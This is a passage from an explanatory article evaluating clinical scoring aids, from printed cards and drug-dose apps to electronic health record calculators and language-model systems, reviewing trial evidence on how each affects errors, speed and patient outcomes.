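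Suppose a simulation gives m₀ = 10% and m₁ = 20%. If a third of scores are interrupted, as in the three-minute example, and users abandon 19% of the interrupted scores, as emergency doctors did with interrupted tasks in general, then m is about 18%. If users abandoned none, m would be about 13%. Interruptions therefore raise the rate of missed alerts by about eight percentage points, about five of which come from abandoned scores.

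## Printed aids, calculators and language models

An external aid is anything outside the user's head that does part of the procedure, such as a printed card, a phone calculator or a language model. An aid can only prevent errors in the steps it takes over, so its value depends on where users make mistakes without it. For example, a doctor who loses the running total when a phone rings would do better with the total on paper. Users also have to fetch the aid and give it facts about the patient, which takes time and creates new opportunities for error.

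### What each aid takes over

| Step | Printed card | Calculator | Language model that reads the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering that a procedure applies | User | User | User, unless the software runs on every note |
| Choosing the right procedure | User | User | Model |
| Recalling the items | Card | Calculator | Model |
| Finding the inputs | User | User, who also types them in | User examines the patient and writes the note; model finds the values in it |
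| Judging the points | User, with the cut-offs in view | Calculator, if it accepts raw values | Model, or a program it calls |
| Adding and comparing | User | Calculator | Model, or a program it calls |
| Acting | User | User | User |

A calculator can take blood pressure as two numbers and apply the cut-offs itself, or it can show a box labelled "systolic under 90, or diastolic 60 or less". With the box, the doctor still judges whether the patient scores the point, and the calculator only adds up the total. The 65-year-old woman with pneumonia had a blood pressure of 124/60. A doctor who stops reading after the normal systolic figure will miss the point and get a total of 2 instead of 3, with or without this kind of calculator. Nurses using early warning scores made far more mistakes looking up points than adding them, so a calculator with tick boxes removes the smaller source of error.

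Standalone calculators also leave clinicians to find the data and type them in, as Aakre, Dziadzko and Herasevich (2017) point out in *Towards automated calculation of evidence-based clinical scores*. For CURB-65, a doctor may take longer to unlock a phone, find the app and enter five values than to add five points mentally. However, a half-completed form keeps the doctor's place during an interruption, unless a call comes in on the same phone.

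### Scoring cards for the Glasgow Coma Scale

The Glasgow Coma Scale measures how conscious a patient is. The clinician gives 1 to 4 points for eye opening, 1 to 5 for speech and 1 to 6 for movement, so totals run from 3 to 15, and a low total means deep unconsciousness. Matching the patient's responses to the right descriptions is harder than adding the three scores, and a card can list all 15 descriptions.

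Feldman, Hart and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled trial of a scoring aid*, tested a scoring card on ambulance staff who had just brought a patient to an American trauma centre. Each person scored one of nine written cases and was randomly assigned to do so with or without the card. Without the card, 22 of 88 people (25%) gave the score that experts had agreed on, compared with 51 of 90 (57%) with it. The difference is 32 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 18 to 45), so the benefit is clear even though the trial was small.

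Even with the card, 43% of users got the total wrong. Across both groups, 62% of participants scored the eyes correctly, 70% speech and 51% movement. If mistakes in the three parts were independent, about 22% of totals would be right (0.62 × 0.70 × 0.51), but 41% were. Some people were probably good at all three parts, and some mistakes may have cancelled out. *Knowledge of Glasgow coma scale by air-rescue physicians* reports that a few Swiss doctors reached the correct total despite scoring parts incorrectly.

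Written cases leave out the examination. *Effects of a scoring aid on glasgow coma score assessment* (Kliem, Tisljar and colleagues, 2024) included it by having doctors assess a nurse trained to act as a crash victim with a Glasgow Coma Score of 8. Of 55 doctors with a scoring card, 62% got the score right, compared with 43% of 54 without one. Doctors with the card were also faster, taking a median of 44 seconds compared with 59. The confidence interval for the gain in accuracy runs from about 1 to 38 percentage points, so the true effect could be very small, and the trial tested only one score.

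Only 55% of doctors with the card and 57% of those without it used the correct technique to examine the patient's movement. A card can show how many points each response scores, but the doctor has to provoke the response properly first. Doctors with the card were also more confident in their answers, although 38% of them were wrong. About a quarter of all participants believed that every patient with a score of 8 or less must have a breathing tube, which Kliem and colleagues regard as a misunderstanding. The card made no clear difference to that belief.

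A before-and-after study in Uganda, *Inter-rater reliability of Glasgow Coma Scale at a Referral Care Facility*, found no significant change in total scores when health workers received a scoring aid. This is weak evidence against such aids because the study compared average scores, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The average was already within half a point of the reference score before anyone had the aid.

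### Apps for children's resuscitation drugs

Preparing a drug for a child takes harder arithmetic than most bedside scores. The clinician multiplies the child's weight by the dose per kilogram, then divides by the concentration in the ampoule. At 0.01 mg per kilogram, a 12 kg child in cardiac arrest needs 0.12 mg of epinephrine (adrenaline), which is 1.2 ml if the ampoule contains 0.1 mg per millilitre. Misplacing the decimal point by one place makes the dose ten times too large or too small. The result is a dose rather than a risk level, but the task shows how a calculator can help with arithmetic under time pressure.

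Several randomised trials have tested apps that do these sums during a simulated resuscitation. *A mobile device application to reduce medication errors* (2019) tested the PedAMINES app on nurses at six Swiss centres, who each prepared continuous infusions both with the app and with a printed table of infusion rates. Siebert, Bloudeau and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of a Mobile App on Prehospital Medication Errors*, tested the same app on paramedics who prepared four drugs for injection. Martínez-Serrano, Ruiz-Rojo and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a Mobile App on Medication Errors*, tested a Spanish app, PEDIDOSIS, on nurses who prepared three injections and two infusion doses.

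| Trial | Participants | Method without the app | Errors without | Errors with | Time to give the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A mobile device application to reduce medication errors* | 128 nurses | Printed table | 75% | 7% | 169 seconds shorter with the app |
| Siebert and colleagues | 150 paramedics | Usual methods | 63% | 6% | 47 seconds shorter with the app |
| Martínez-Serrano and colleagues | 105 nurses | Tables, calculators, phones or nothing | 36% | 15% | No shorter; about 20 seconds longer for one drug |

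The Spanish figures count doses more than 10% off target. The Swiss trials used the same margin but also counted some other failures, such as needing help with the calculation.

In the 2019 trial, an app did much better than a printed aid. A printed table saves the nurse from remembering the rates but leaves several calculations to do. The app also helped paramedics most with the drugs that took the most steps to prepare. Without it, they made errors in 20% of the dextrose doses and in all of the sodium bicarbonate doses, which had to be diluted. With it, the error rate was about 5% for each drug.

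The app made errors rare, but some were still large. Eight of the paramedics' doses with the app were overdoses, the largest of which was ten times the prescribed dose. Evaluators should report the size of the remaining errors as well as their number, because one tenfold overdose can matter more than several doses that are 12% off.

The Spanish trial found a smaller benefit, perhaps because nurses in the comparison group could already use calculators and phones. Nurses using the app still got nearly half of the norepinephrine doses at least slightly wrong, compared with 77% without it. Even when an app displays the right volume, the nurse still has to draw it up correctly. By chance, the app group also included more nurses who had not handled drugs in a child's resuscitation during the past year (62%, compared with 38%), which may have made the app look less useful than it is.

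All three teams tested apps that they or their colleagues had developed. In the two trials with injections, the researchers told participants the child's weight and trained the app users just before the test. In an ambulance, someone has to estimate the weight. If the paramedic guesses 15 kg for a 12 kg child, every dose will be 25% too high, and the app can't correct that. Siebert and colleagues also note that months may pass between training and real use.

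A calculator for CURB-65 can't produce gains this large, because the score involves so little arithmetic. In the classroom exercise, nurses got far more early warning scores right with a handheld computer. That result is a better guide to how much a calculator helps with scores that have several bands per item.

### When the calculator is wrong

A calculator with a wrong formula repeats the same error every time, unlike a person, whose slips vary from patient to patient. Bierbrier, Lo and Wu tested 14 phone apps in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Smartphone Medical Calculation Apps* (2014), entering ten test cases for each of up to 13 functions. They found 17 errors in 1,240 tests (1.4%) and concluded that most apps were accurate.

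Most of the errors behind that average concerned MELD, a score for the severity of liver disease. The version that the US transplant network used at the time capped creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, at 4 mg/dL, and eight of the 14 apps failed to apply the cap properly. In one case, this raised the predicted risk of death from 53% to 71%. A missing cap affects the score only when creatinine is above 4 mg/dL, so the overall error rate depends on how many such patients the tester includes. These patients are among the sickest.

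Calculators for insulin doses did much worse. Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues (2015), in *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, examined 46 apps intended for patients with diabetes:

- 91% did not check all numbers for plausibility, and some accepted negative values
- 59% calculated a dose even when a value was missing
- 67% carried a risk of an inappropriate dose, for example by treating a missing blood glucose as a reading of zero
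- 37% did not always update the dose when the user changed an input

Only one app had none of the faults the team looked for. Both audits tested apps from 2013, which developers may since have corrected or withdrawn, so the percentages don't describe today's apps. The types of fault are still worth testing for. A CURB-65 calculator that treats a pending urea result as normal has the same flaw as an insulin calculator that treats a missing reading as zero.

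Apps can also give different answers because medical knowledge is unsettled. *Unterstützung der Opioidrotation mithilfe von Online-Apps* (Wandrey, Behnel and Tafelski, 2022) tested 17 apps on 16 cases in which a patient switches from one opioid painkiller to another. For a patient moving from a fentanyl patch to hydromorphone tablets, a German guideline gives 24 mg a day. The apps' answers ranged from 71% below that dose to 179% above it (about 7 to 67 mg). One app did not account for whether the drug was swallowed, worn as a patch or injected. Only 11 apps cited any source for their conversion factors, and one of those cited Wikipedia.

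The guideline's conversion factors come from expert consensus, and published factors vary widely, so not every difference between apps is a programming error. Clinicians also disagree when they don't use apps. In *Barriers to Safe Opioid Prescribing in Al-Ahsa Hospitals*, a pharmacist describes asking three doctors to convert the same patch and getting three different answers. A hospital can at least choose one table of factors and one calculator that uses it.

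Labels on the form can be ambiguous too. *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools* (Deb, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed MDCalc, a website of clinical calculators. Of 84 tools that asked for sex or gender, 16 had a label that didn't match the answer choices, usually "gender" with the options male and female. Deb and colleagues did not measure how many results this changed. The mismatch makes no difference for most patients, but a clinician treating a transgender patient can't tell which answer the formula needs.

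In the audits of arithmetic, researchers entered the test values themselves and knew what they were testing. The error rates therefore exclude typing slips, values from the wrong patient's record and the choice of an unsuitable calculator. Confusing units is an obvious risk. A doctor who types a urea nitrogen result of 15 mg/dL (about 5.4 mmol/litre of urea, which is below the CURB-65 cut-off) into a field for mmol/litre gives the patient an extra point. Clinicians can also use CURB-65 for the wrong patients, such as those who caught pneumonia in hospital, even when the arithmetic is correct.

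Before a trial with users, an evaluator can check a calculator in an hour or two with cases on each side of every cut-off, extreme values, missing inputs, and results in the local laboratory's units. Someone has to repeat the check after each update.

### Language models that choose and run a rule

A language model can in principle take over two steps that cards and calculators leave to the user, choosing the procedure and finding the inputs in the notes. Xiang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *CDR-Agent*, built a system that does this with 15 decision rules for injured patients. It works in three stages:

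1. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, compares the doctor's note with a description of each rule. The system selects any rule whose similarity to the note is unusually high.
2. A language model extracts the facts that each selected rule needs. The system then drops rules that don't suit the patient, such as a children's rule for an adult.
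3. An ordinary program, which the team wrote from the published rule, works out the result.

The language model therefore never applies the rule or does the arithmetic. For comparison, the team gave the note and all 15 rules at once to GPT-4o, the model used in the system, and asked it for the results.

The researchers used 400 notes that GPT-4o wrote from research data on injured children, with every value present, and 144 notes from public collections. The paper describes the public notes as real-world, though 47 of them come from a set of medical exam questions.

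| | Constructed notes: CDR-Agent | Constructed notes: GPT-4o alone | Public notes: CDR-Agent | Public notes: GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected exactly the right rules | 98% | 42% | 51% | 43% |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 82% | 68% | 94% |
| Specificity | 69% | 71% | 98% | 65% |
| Seconds per note | 1.2 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 8.7 |

On tidy, complete notes, the system was clearly better than the model alone. On the public notes, it chose exactly the right rules only half the time, and its sensitivity was much lower. The sensitivity and specificity figures cover only the rules the system selected correctly, so a rule it overlooked does not count as a missed alert.

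The low sensitivity comes at least partly from how the system handles missing information. If a note doesn't mention a finding, the system fills in a value that does not lead to a scan. This is risky with the NEXUS criteria, which let a doctor skip the neck scan only after establishing that five danger signs are all absent. If a note mentions none of the five, the program outputs "Imaging not necessary", even if nobody examined the neck. Xiang and colleagues call this behaviour cautious because it avoids unnecessary imaging. They say that clinicians could supply the missing facts in practice, but their tests left this out.

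The figures also don't measure how accurately the system carried out the rules. For the constructed notes, the correct answer was whether the child turned out to have the injury, so the result mixes the rule's accuracy with the system's. For the public notes, the correct answer was whether GPT-4o judged from the text that the patient had received a scan, which depends on what the doctors decided. The team could have measured the system's rates of missed and false alerts by running each rule on the original research data and counting how often the system's answer differed.

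Writing each rule as a program by hand is slow, but calculators that aren't written by hand can also contain errors. *AgentMD* describes a large collection of risk calculators for a language model to use. Three people checked 100 of them and found the calculation correct in 87.6% of checks and the interpretation of the result correct in 89.0%. A model that calls a faulty calculator will get the wrong answer even if it reads the note correctly.

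### Language models and the arithmetic

The best-known test of language models as medical calculators is MedCalc-Bench, which Khandekar and colleagues published in 2024. Each of its roughly 1,000 questions requires a model to calculate one of 55 scores or measurements from a patient's note. The model has to supply the formula, find the values in the note and do the arithmetic. GPT-4, the best performer at the time, got about half of the questions right.

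*From Scores to Steps* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) later marked the formula, the inputs and the arithmetic separately. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 63% to 44%, because the original marking had accepted some answers with mistakes in the working. In the same way, a coma score can have the correct total even though its parts are wrong.

*Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (Goodell et al., 2025) compared language models with and without calculator programs written for each task. With the programs, wrong answers fell from 64% to 4.8% for a GPT-based model and from 88% to 16% for a Llama model.

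All these scores come from models that developers have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how often a model of late 2026 would make errors. Current models are far better at mathematics, so arithmetic is unlikely to be their main weakness. But no model can find a breathing rate that nobody wrote down, or tell from the note alone that a nurse guessed the rate recorded there. An evaluator should test the exact version that staff will use, on the hospital's own notes, and repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

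The tests also leave out the clinician. In an emergency department, the doctor may write the note after deciding about the scan, so a system that needs the note would give its answer too late. CDR-Agent's time of 1.2 seconds doesn't include writing the note, supplying missing facts or checking what the model extracted. Checking every value against the patient may use up any time saved, but a doctor who skips the checks will act on the model's mistakes.

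### Whether anyone opens the aid

Kliem and colleagues have seen many doctors and nurses carry a coma scale card but hardly ever use it. They suggest that staff may think it takes too long in an emergency or worry about looking incompetent. A trial that hands people an aid can't detect whether they would leave it unused at work.

Let u be the share of patients for whom users consult the aid, e₁ the error rate with it and e₀ the error rate without it. If users are as likely to fetch it for easy patients as for hard ones, the error rate on the ward is

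e = u × e₁ + (1 − u) × e₀.

In Feldman and colleagues' trial, the error rate was 43% with the card (e₁) and 75% without it (e₀). If ambulance staff used the card for only one patient in four, the error rate would be 67%, and the benefit would fall from 32 percentage points to 8.

To measure u, an evaluator can run a simulation some weeks after training, leaving the card or app where staff normally keep it without mentioning it. The evaluator then records whether each participant fetched the aid, how long it took to get a result, which procedure they chose and what they entered. The patients should include one whom the score doesn't suit and one with a missing input. If the aid is a language model, the evaluator can also plant a wrong value among the extracted facts, such as a breathing rate of 18 for a patient taking 30 breaths a minute, and count how many users correct it before they act.

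## Building the procedure into the electronic health record

A card or an app can prevent errors only if clinicians take it out and use it. The electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' records and lets clinicians place orders, is usually already open and contains some of the inputs. A hospital can build a score into the EHR as a calculator that users open, as a score that the software fills in automatically, or as an alert that appears unprompted.

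| Step | Calculator inside the record | Score filled in automatically | Alert that appears unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering that the procedure applies | User | Software, but someone has to look at the result | Software |
| Finding the inputs | User, who types them in | Software, from whatever staff have recorded | Software, or the user after the alert opens a form |
| Adding and comparing | Software | Software | Software |
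| Acting | User | User | User |
| Typical failure | Nobody opens it | Nobody notices a missing or outdated input | The user dismisses it |

Real systems often mix these forms. An alert may open a calculator, for example, and the user then has to supply the inputs.

### A calculator for children's early warning scores

Dean, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Accuracy and Timeliness of Nursing Documentation of Pediatric Early Warning Scores*, studied a calculator at a children's hospital in Washington, DC. The hospital's score rates a child's breathing, circulation and behaviour. Nurses have to notify a doctor at a total of 3 and call the rapid response team at 5 or more. They used to work out the total in their heads and type it into the record later. From September 2015 they typed in the components instead, and the software added them up and displayed the required action.

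The team reviewed children who had needed the rapid response team or an unplanned move to intensive care. For each child, reviewers checked the highest score from the previous 24 hours against the recorded vital signs.

| | Before (1,411 charts) | After (998 charts) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate scores | 71% | 100% |
| Median delay between taking the vital signs and charting the score | 54 minutes | 20 minutes |
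| The same delay for scores of 0 to 2 | 82 minutes | 46 minutes |
| For scores of 3 or 4 | 45 minutes | 13 minutes |
| For scores of 5 or more | 41 minutes | 15 minutes |

Correctly programmed software always adds correctly, so the 100% shows that the hospital programmed the calculator properly but doesn't show whether the inputs were right. Dean and colleagues also counted a score as wrong only if it was too low, because a high one might reflect a sign, such as poor circulation, that the vital signs don't show. The 71% therefore doesn't count any scores that nurses had made too high as errors, although hand-scoring errors on other wards mostly made scores too low.

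The shorter delay is better evidence of a benefit, because software doesn't guarantee it. Other staff could see a score of 5 or more about 26 minutes sooner. Some of that time may not have mattered, because a nurse who had calculated a score of 6 mentally could call for help before charting it. Nurses made 87% of the mandatory calls to the rapid response team before the change and 94% after it, though the hospital tracked these calls for only four months afterward.

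The study also left out children whose scores were wrongly low but who recovered without anyone calling for help. The team therefore can't say how often the calculator corrects scores on the rest of the ward, where most children are stable.

Arrests outside intensive care fell from 0.31 to 0.11 per 1,000 patient days, starting two months after the change. Other projects to reduce arrests were running at the same time, and the team doesn't attribute the drop to the calculator. It does warn that nurses may forget how to work out the score themselves, which matters when the record system is down. The hospital keeps a scoring table on the electronic form, but nurses can't see it during an outage. An evaluator can check whether nurses still remember the method by asking them to score a few invented patients on paper a year after the calculator is introduced.

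### A score that fills itself in

A nurse using a calculator still has to enter the components of the score. Lockwood, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPEWS*, removed that step at a children's hospital in Colorado. Their program takes its inputs from fields that nurses, doctors and respiratory therapists already fill in, and recalculates the score whenever a field changes.

The program ran silently for four and a half months while nurses kept scoring by hand, using a card on their badges. At four every morning the researchers collected both scores, which gave them 23,514 pairs from 5,384 patients. This is a stronger design than a before-and-after study because it compares two scores for the same child at the same moment.

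To measure accuracy, the team checked whether the breathing part of each score was at least as high as the recorded breathing rate required. By that test, 86% of the nurses' scores and 99.97% of the program's were accurate. The program's other seven scores failed only because of a mistake in the analysis, which used each child's age in months where the program used days. As in Washington, the program's result was bound to be nearly perfect. The 86% is the useful figure, but it probably overstates the nurses' accuracy, because the test covers only one part of the score and detects only errors that made that part too low.

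Calculating the score correctly barely changed how well it predicted calls to the rapid response team in the next 24 hours. The program's AUROC was 0.01 higher than the nurses' (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04). The study was designed only to show that the program was not much worse than the nurses, and it did. But if one manual score in seven was wrong, a reader might expect a larger improvement.

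There were only 132 such calls to predict, so a modest gain could have gone undetected. Staff saw only the manual score, and a high one may have prompted some of the calls. Lockwood and colleagues also suspect that, much as happened on the Oxford surgical ward, nurses enter a 0 or 1 without consulting the card when they aren't worried, and a higher number when they are. Such a score would predict well because it includes the nurse's opinion, but it would defeat the purpose of an early warning score, which is supposed to rise before anyone is worried. A better test of this than AUROC would be to compare how many hours before each emergency the two scores first crossed the threshold.

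The two scores also disagreed more than the accuracy figures suggest. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.59 for breathing but only 0.23 for behaviour and 0.20 for circulation, partly because the team updated the normal ranges for vital signs when it wrote the program. The automatic scores averaged 0.65 and the manual ones 0.34. A hospital that switched from manual to automatic scoring and kept its old threshold would probably get more alerts. AUROC would not show this increase because it does not depend on the threshold, but the hospital can use the silent period to count the alerts.

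### Electronic observations across a hospital

Nottingham University Hospitals in England also automated the call for help. *The Impact of an Electronic Patient Bedside Observation and Handover System* (Lang, Simmonds and colleagues, 2019) describes how the trust gave phones and tablets to more than 6,000 staff. A nurse enters the vital signs at the bedside, and the software calculates the early warning score. If the score is high, the software immediately messages senior staff or the critical care outreach team.

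The trust's own timings showed that each set of observations took 1 minute 23 seconds less. At 7,500 sets a day, that saves about 170 hours of nursing time daily, though each saving is too short for most other tasks. Unplanned admissions to critical care fell by about 10%. Staff reports of safety incidents involving the early warning policy fell by about half on wards with the system, but not on the others.

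The comparison between wards is the most persuasive of these results, because a hospital-wide change would have affected both groups. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that the trust was running a separate programme on deteriorating patients at the time. Their figures on how staff spent the day are weaker. The share of time doctors spent with patients rose from 2.9% to 7.3%, but the researchers watched doctors in seven sessions before the change and 47 after it, partly on different kinds of ward.

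Unplanned critical care admissions fell in Nottingham, while unplanned transfers to intensive care in Washington rose from 10.2 to 12.4 per 1,000 patient days. Either change could be an improvement, because earlier treatment on the ward can make a transfer unnecessary, and earlier recognition can lead to a transfer that would otherwise have come too late. An evaluator should therefore state beforehand which direction would count as an improvement, or choose an outcome such as arrests on the ward, where fewer is plainly better.

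### Whether the inputs arrive in time

Early warning scores are easy to automate because nurses record vital signs as numbers every few hours. Many other scores depend on findings that doctors describe in words, or don't write down until the end of a shift. Perry, Hossain and Taylor (2018), in *Assessment of the Feasibility of automated, real-time clinical decision support*, examined this problem for CURB-65 and the HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious heart problem in patients with chest pain. They reviewed 145 records for CURB-65 and 143 for HEART from five emergency departments in one American hospital system. They counted an item as structured if it was in a field designed for it, where a program could find it.

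| Score | Item | Records with the item in structured form | Median minutes from arrival to entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURB-65 | Confusion | 97% | 383 |
| | Urea | 81% | 88 |
| | Respiratory rate | 100% | 7 |
| | Blood pressure | 99% | 7 |
| | Age | 100% | 9 |
| HEART | History | 90% | 348 |
| | Electrocardiogram (heart tracing) | 46% | 354 |
| | Age | 100% | 10 |
| | Risk factors | 89% | 342 |
| | Troponin (a blood test for heart damage) | 84% | 88 |

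The median patient left the department after 280 minutes in the CURB-65 group and 248 in the HEART group. Confusion, a CURB-65 item, usually appeared in the record more than an hour and a half after the patient left. Perry and colleagues report that all the items were in structured form before departure for 21% of CURB-65 patients and 11% of HEART patients.

They also report that 26.8% of CURB-65 records and 67.8% of HEART records had every item entered in structured form at some point, but these totals contradict their counts. Only 33 CURB-65 items were missing across the 145 records, so at least 112 records (77%) must have been complete. At most 46% of HEART records can have been complete, because the rest had no structured heart tracing. Swapping the two totals would make the HEART figure possible, but the CURB-65 figure would still be too low. The times of entry don't depend on these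 totals, and they still show that a fully automatic CURB-65 would usually come too late in these departments.

Software that reads free text would not have solved the problem, because doctors who described confusion in their notes did so a median of 407 minutes after arrival, even later than in the structured field. Text search helps more by widening the range of data a program can find. Perry and colleagues cite a survey by Aakre's group of 168 scores, of which a program could calculate 26 from objective structured data alone and 43 with the help of text search.

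A late item doesn't have to stop the software, because the other items often settle the answer. If a unit-weighted checklist has s points so far and k items are missing, the final total lies between s and s + k. For CURB-65 with only confusion missing and a threshold of 3:

- at 3 or 4 points, the patient is over the threshold whatever the mental test shows
- at 0 or 1 point, the patient can't reach it
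- at exactly 2 points, the result depends on confusion

The software needs to prompt the doctor to test for confusion only when a patient has 2 points. If it only displays the "2", the doctor has no reason to do the test.

### Prediction rules in primary care

The record can also prompt the user for missing inputs. Thomas McGinn and colleagues tried this in a trial of "integrated clinical prediction rules" at one American academic centre, aiming to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for infections that antibiotics don't cure. When a patient came in with a sore throat or a possible chest infection, the record offered the doctor a short score to complete, and the result led to a ready-made set of orders. Doctors used the tool in 58% of visits, and prescribing for the relevant infections fell by 35%.

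*Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Antibiotic Prescribing for Acute Respiratory Infections* (Mann, Hess and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger repeat of the trial, involving several of the same researchers. They randomly assigned 33 practices in Wisconsin and Utah to have the tool or not, and followed 100,573 visits. Clinicians in both groups had a teaching session on the scores. Both adult scores were unit-weighted checklists. The pneumonia score gives one point each for a temperature above 100 °F, a pulse above 100, crackles in the lungs, reduced breath sounds and the absence of asthma.

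| | Practices with the tool | Practices without it |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in which clinicians completed the score | 6.9% | Not applicable |
| Visits in which they signed the linked orders | 0.9% | Not applicable |
| Visits with an antibiotic prescription | 35% | 36% |

Orders for throat tests and chest X-rays didn't differ significantly either. Use was low from the start and fell steadily over nearly three years.

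The trial can't show whether the scores change prescribing when someone completes them. Suppose that in the first trial the whole 35% reduction came from the 58% of visits in which doctors used the tool. Prescribing in those visits would then have fallen by 0.35 / 0.58, or about 60%. With the tool in use at 6.9% of visits, the same effect would reduce prescribing overall by

0.60 × 0.069 ≈ 4%.

The second trial's confidence interval runs from 13% fewer prescriptions to 11% more, so it is compatible with both an effect of that size and no effect. The trial does establish that installing the tool had no measurable effect.

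The low use is surprising, because the researchers had watched clinicians at work, tested the tool with them and adapted it to each site. Mann and colleagues think adapting the tool may have reduced its use. Clinicians wanted the prompt earlier in the visit, and in some practices the designers placed it where it wouldn't disrupt anyone, so clinicians may have overlooked it. Some clinicians also had medical assistants prepare their notes, which bypassed the usual trigger. The tool had to compete with more alerts, too. Primary care doctors at the first centre saw only a handful in 2009, whereas many American institutions now have hundreds aimed at them. Finally, doctors may have felt they didn't need help with a sore throat.

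Low use of decision support has undermined other trials. *Effects of Documentation-Based Decision Support on Chronic Disease Management* reports a trial that randomly assigned some primary care doctors to have support for heart disease and diabetes built into their notes, and attributes the small effects mostly to doctors seldom using it.

The researchers next gave the respiratory scores to nurses. According to *Barriers and Enablers for Sustaining Nurse-Led Use of Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026), earlier evidence suggested that nurses would use the scores more than doctors would, and a multicentre trial of nurse-led use has now finished. *Nursing Performance Using Clinical Prediction Rules for Acute Respiratory Infection Management* (2025) gives some indication of how well nurses carry out the scores. It reports a simulation in which 40 nurses and five primary care doctors each assessed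 six invented patients. All the nurses handled the low-risk sore throat correctly, compared with 80% of the doctors, but one doctor's mistake could produce that gap. Accuracy on the patients with a cough varied widely. A nurse can therefore be safe with one embedded score and unreliable with another, so an evaluator has to test each score separately.

Few trials of prediction rules measure what happens to patients. Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care*, found 27 randomised trials of diagnostic rules for 14 conditions. The main outcome in most of them was a decision, such as whether to order a test, and most had a high or uncertain risk of bias in at least half of the areas the reviewers checked.

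### Pneumonia support in hospitals

The most striking result on patients' survival comes from ePNa, decision support for pneumonia that is built into the record. *A Pragmatic, Stepped-Wedge, Cluster-controlled Clinical Trial* (Dean, Vines and colleagues, 2022), by a different group from the one that studied the children's calculator, tested ePNa in the emergency departments of 16 American community hospitals. The hospitals adopted it one cluster at a time, and the trial compared patients before and after each switch.

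Deaths within 30 days fell from 8.6% to 4.8%, according to McKnight's Senior Living. After adjustment for severity of illness, the odds of death were 0.62 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.79). The review *Non-antimicrobial interventions in recovery from community-acquired pneumonia in adults* (2026) reports that the time to the first antibiotic and the choice between home and hospital also improved, but readmissions did not change.

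It is hard to see how the software could have saved as many lives as the odds ratio of 0.62 implies. Applied to a death rate of 8.6%, that ratio gives about 5.5%, or three fewer deaths per 100 patients. The share of patients who received guideline-recommended antibiotics rose from 83.5% to 90.2%, or about seven more per 100. To explain the whole effect, better antibiotics would have had to save nearly half of those seven. Faster treatment, better choices about admission, and changes in care unrelated to ePNa over the three years may account for some of the rest. AJMC's *Study finds electronic clinical decision support tool improves mortality* notes that the researchers could not repeat the analysis for only those patients whose doctors used the tool, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

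Harvard Pilgrim Health Care's *The INSPIRE-ASP PNA Trial* describes another large trial, which involved 59 American hospitals. In some of them, a prompt showed doctors the calculated probability that a patient with pneumonia had a resistant infection as they ordered antibiotics. According to a commentary in ACP JournalWise, doctors in hospitals with the prompt prescribed fewer broad-spectrum antibiotics, and their patients spent no longer in hospital and were no more likely to need intensive care. Unlike the doctors in Wisconsin and Utah, these doctors had no form to complete. But their hospitals also received monthly coaching and feedback reports, while the comparison hospitals received only educational material, so the trial could not isolate the effect of the prompt.

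There is still little evidence on AI in this role. *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections* (2026) found only three studies of systems in actual use, one of which was the ePNa trial. In another, 11.5% of patients with a particular bacterial infection died within 14 days with the system, compared with 15.1% without it. The reviewers rate the risk of bias in the three studies as moderate to serious. Only one study randomised participants to parallel groups, and it relied on health workers' own reports for key outcomes.

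*Changing Empirical Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns Through a Clinical Decision Support System*, a 2026 Italian study, followed 15 family paediatricians across 7,138 respiratory infections. Some of the paediatricians had guideline-based advice and weight-based doses in their record software. Use of recommended antibiotics rose, but the increase in amoxicillin was statistically significant only for pneumonia.

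### When the software is wrong

Building a procedure into the record prevents users' addition errors but introduces software errors, which users then have to catch. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, by Lyell and colleagues, measured how often they do. The researchers asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list of drugs included one that was dangerous for that patient. The system gave a correct alert for three patients, failed to flag the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one instead for another three, and gave no support for the remaining three.

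| Support | Students missed the dangerous drug | Students left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts reduced missed dangers by 41 percentage points. Incorrect support increased them by 29 points, even though the students had an accurate drug reference one click away and the researchers had warned them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always check.

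These figures can be combined into an estimate for software that fails some of the time. If it misses a share w of dangerous drugs, users miss

(1 − w) × 8.3% + w × 77.8%.

For software that misses one danger in 20, this is about 12%, far lower than the 49% without support, though the software's failures cause a third of the remaining mistakes. Support would do more harm than good on this measure only if it missed more than about 59% of the dangers. The calculation doesn't count patients who go without safe drugs because of false alarms. It also assumes that users behave the same however reliable the software is, which is probably wrong. Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that people catch fewer failures when a system almost always works, and the system in their experiment was wrong half the time.

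AHRQ PSNet's *Reduced verification of medication alerts increases prescribing errors*, a later analysis, suggests that decision support can lead to prescribing errors because users check less. It reports that students opened the drug reference less often when they had decision support, even when the support was wrong.

The same experiment detected no effect of interruptions. Students given incorrect support in simple cases missed the dangerous drug 79% of the time, whether or not they were interrupted. But the design may have hidden some harm. The interruption came only when a student was looking at drug information, and the analysis excluded scenarios in which it never came. So the students in the interrupted scenarios were all checking drug information, and they might have done better than average without the interruption.

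An evaluator of an automatic score can copy the basic design by having clinicians assess some simulated patients with a correct score on the screen, some with a score based on an outdated or missing input, and some with no score. Comparing the number of missed alerts in each group shows how much the software helps and how much harm its failures do. For CURB-65, a good test case for a faulty score is a confused patient whose displayed total is 2 because nobody has entered the mental test result.

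### How hard an alert should interrupt

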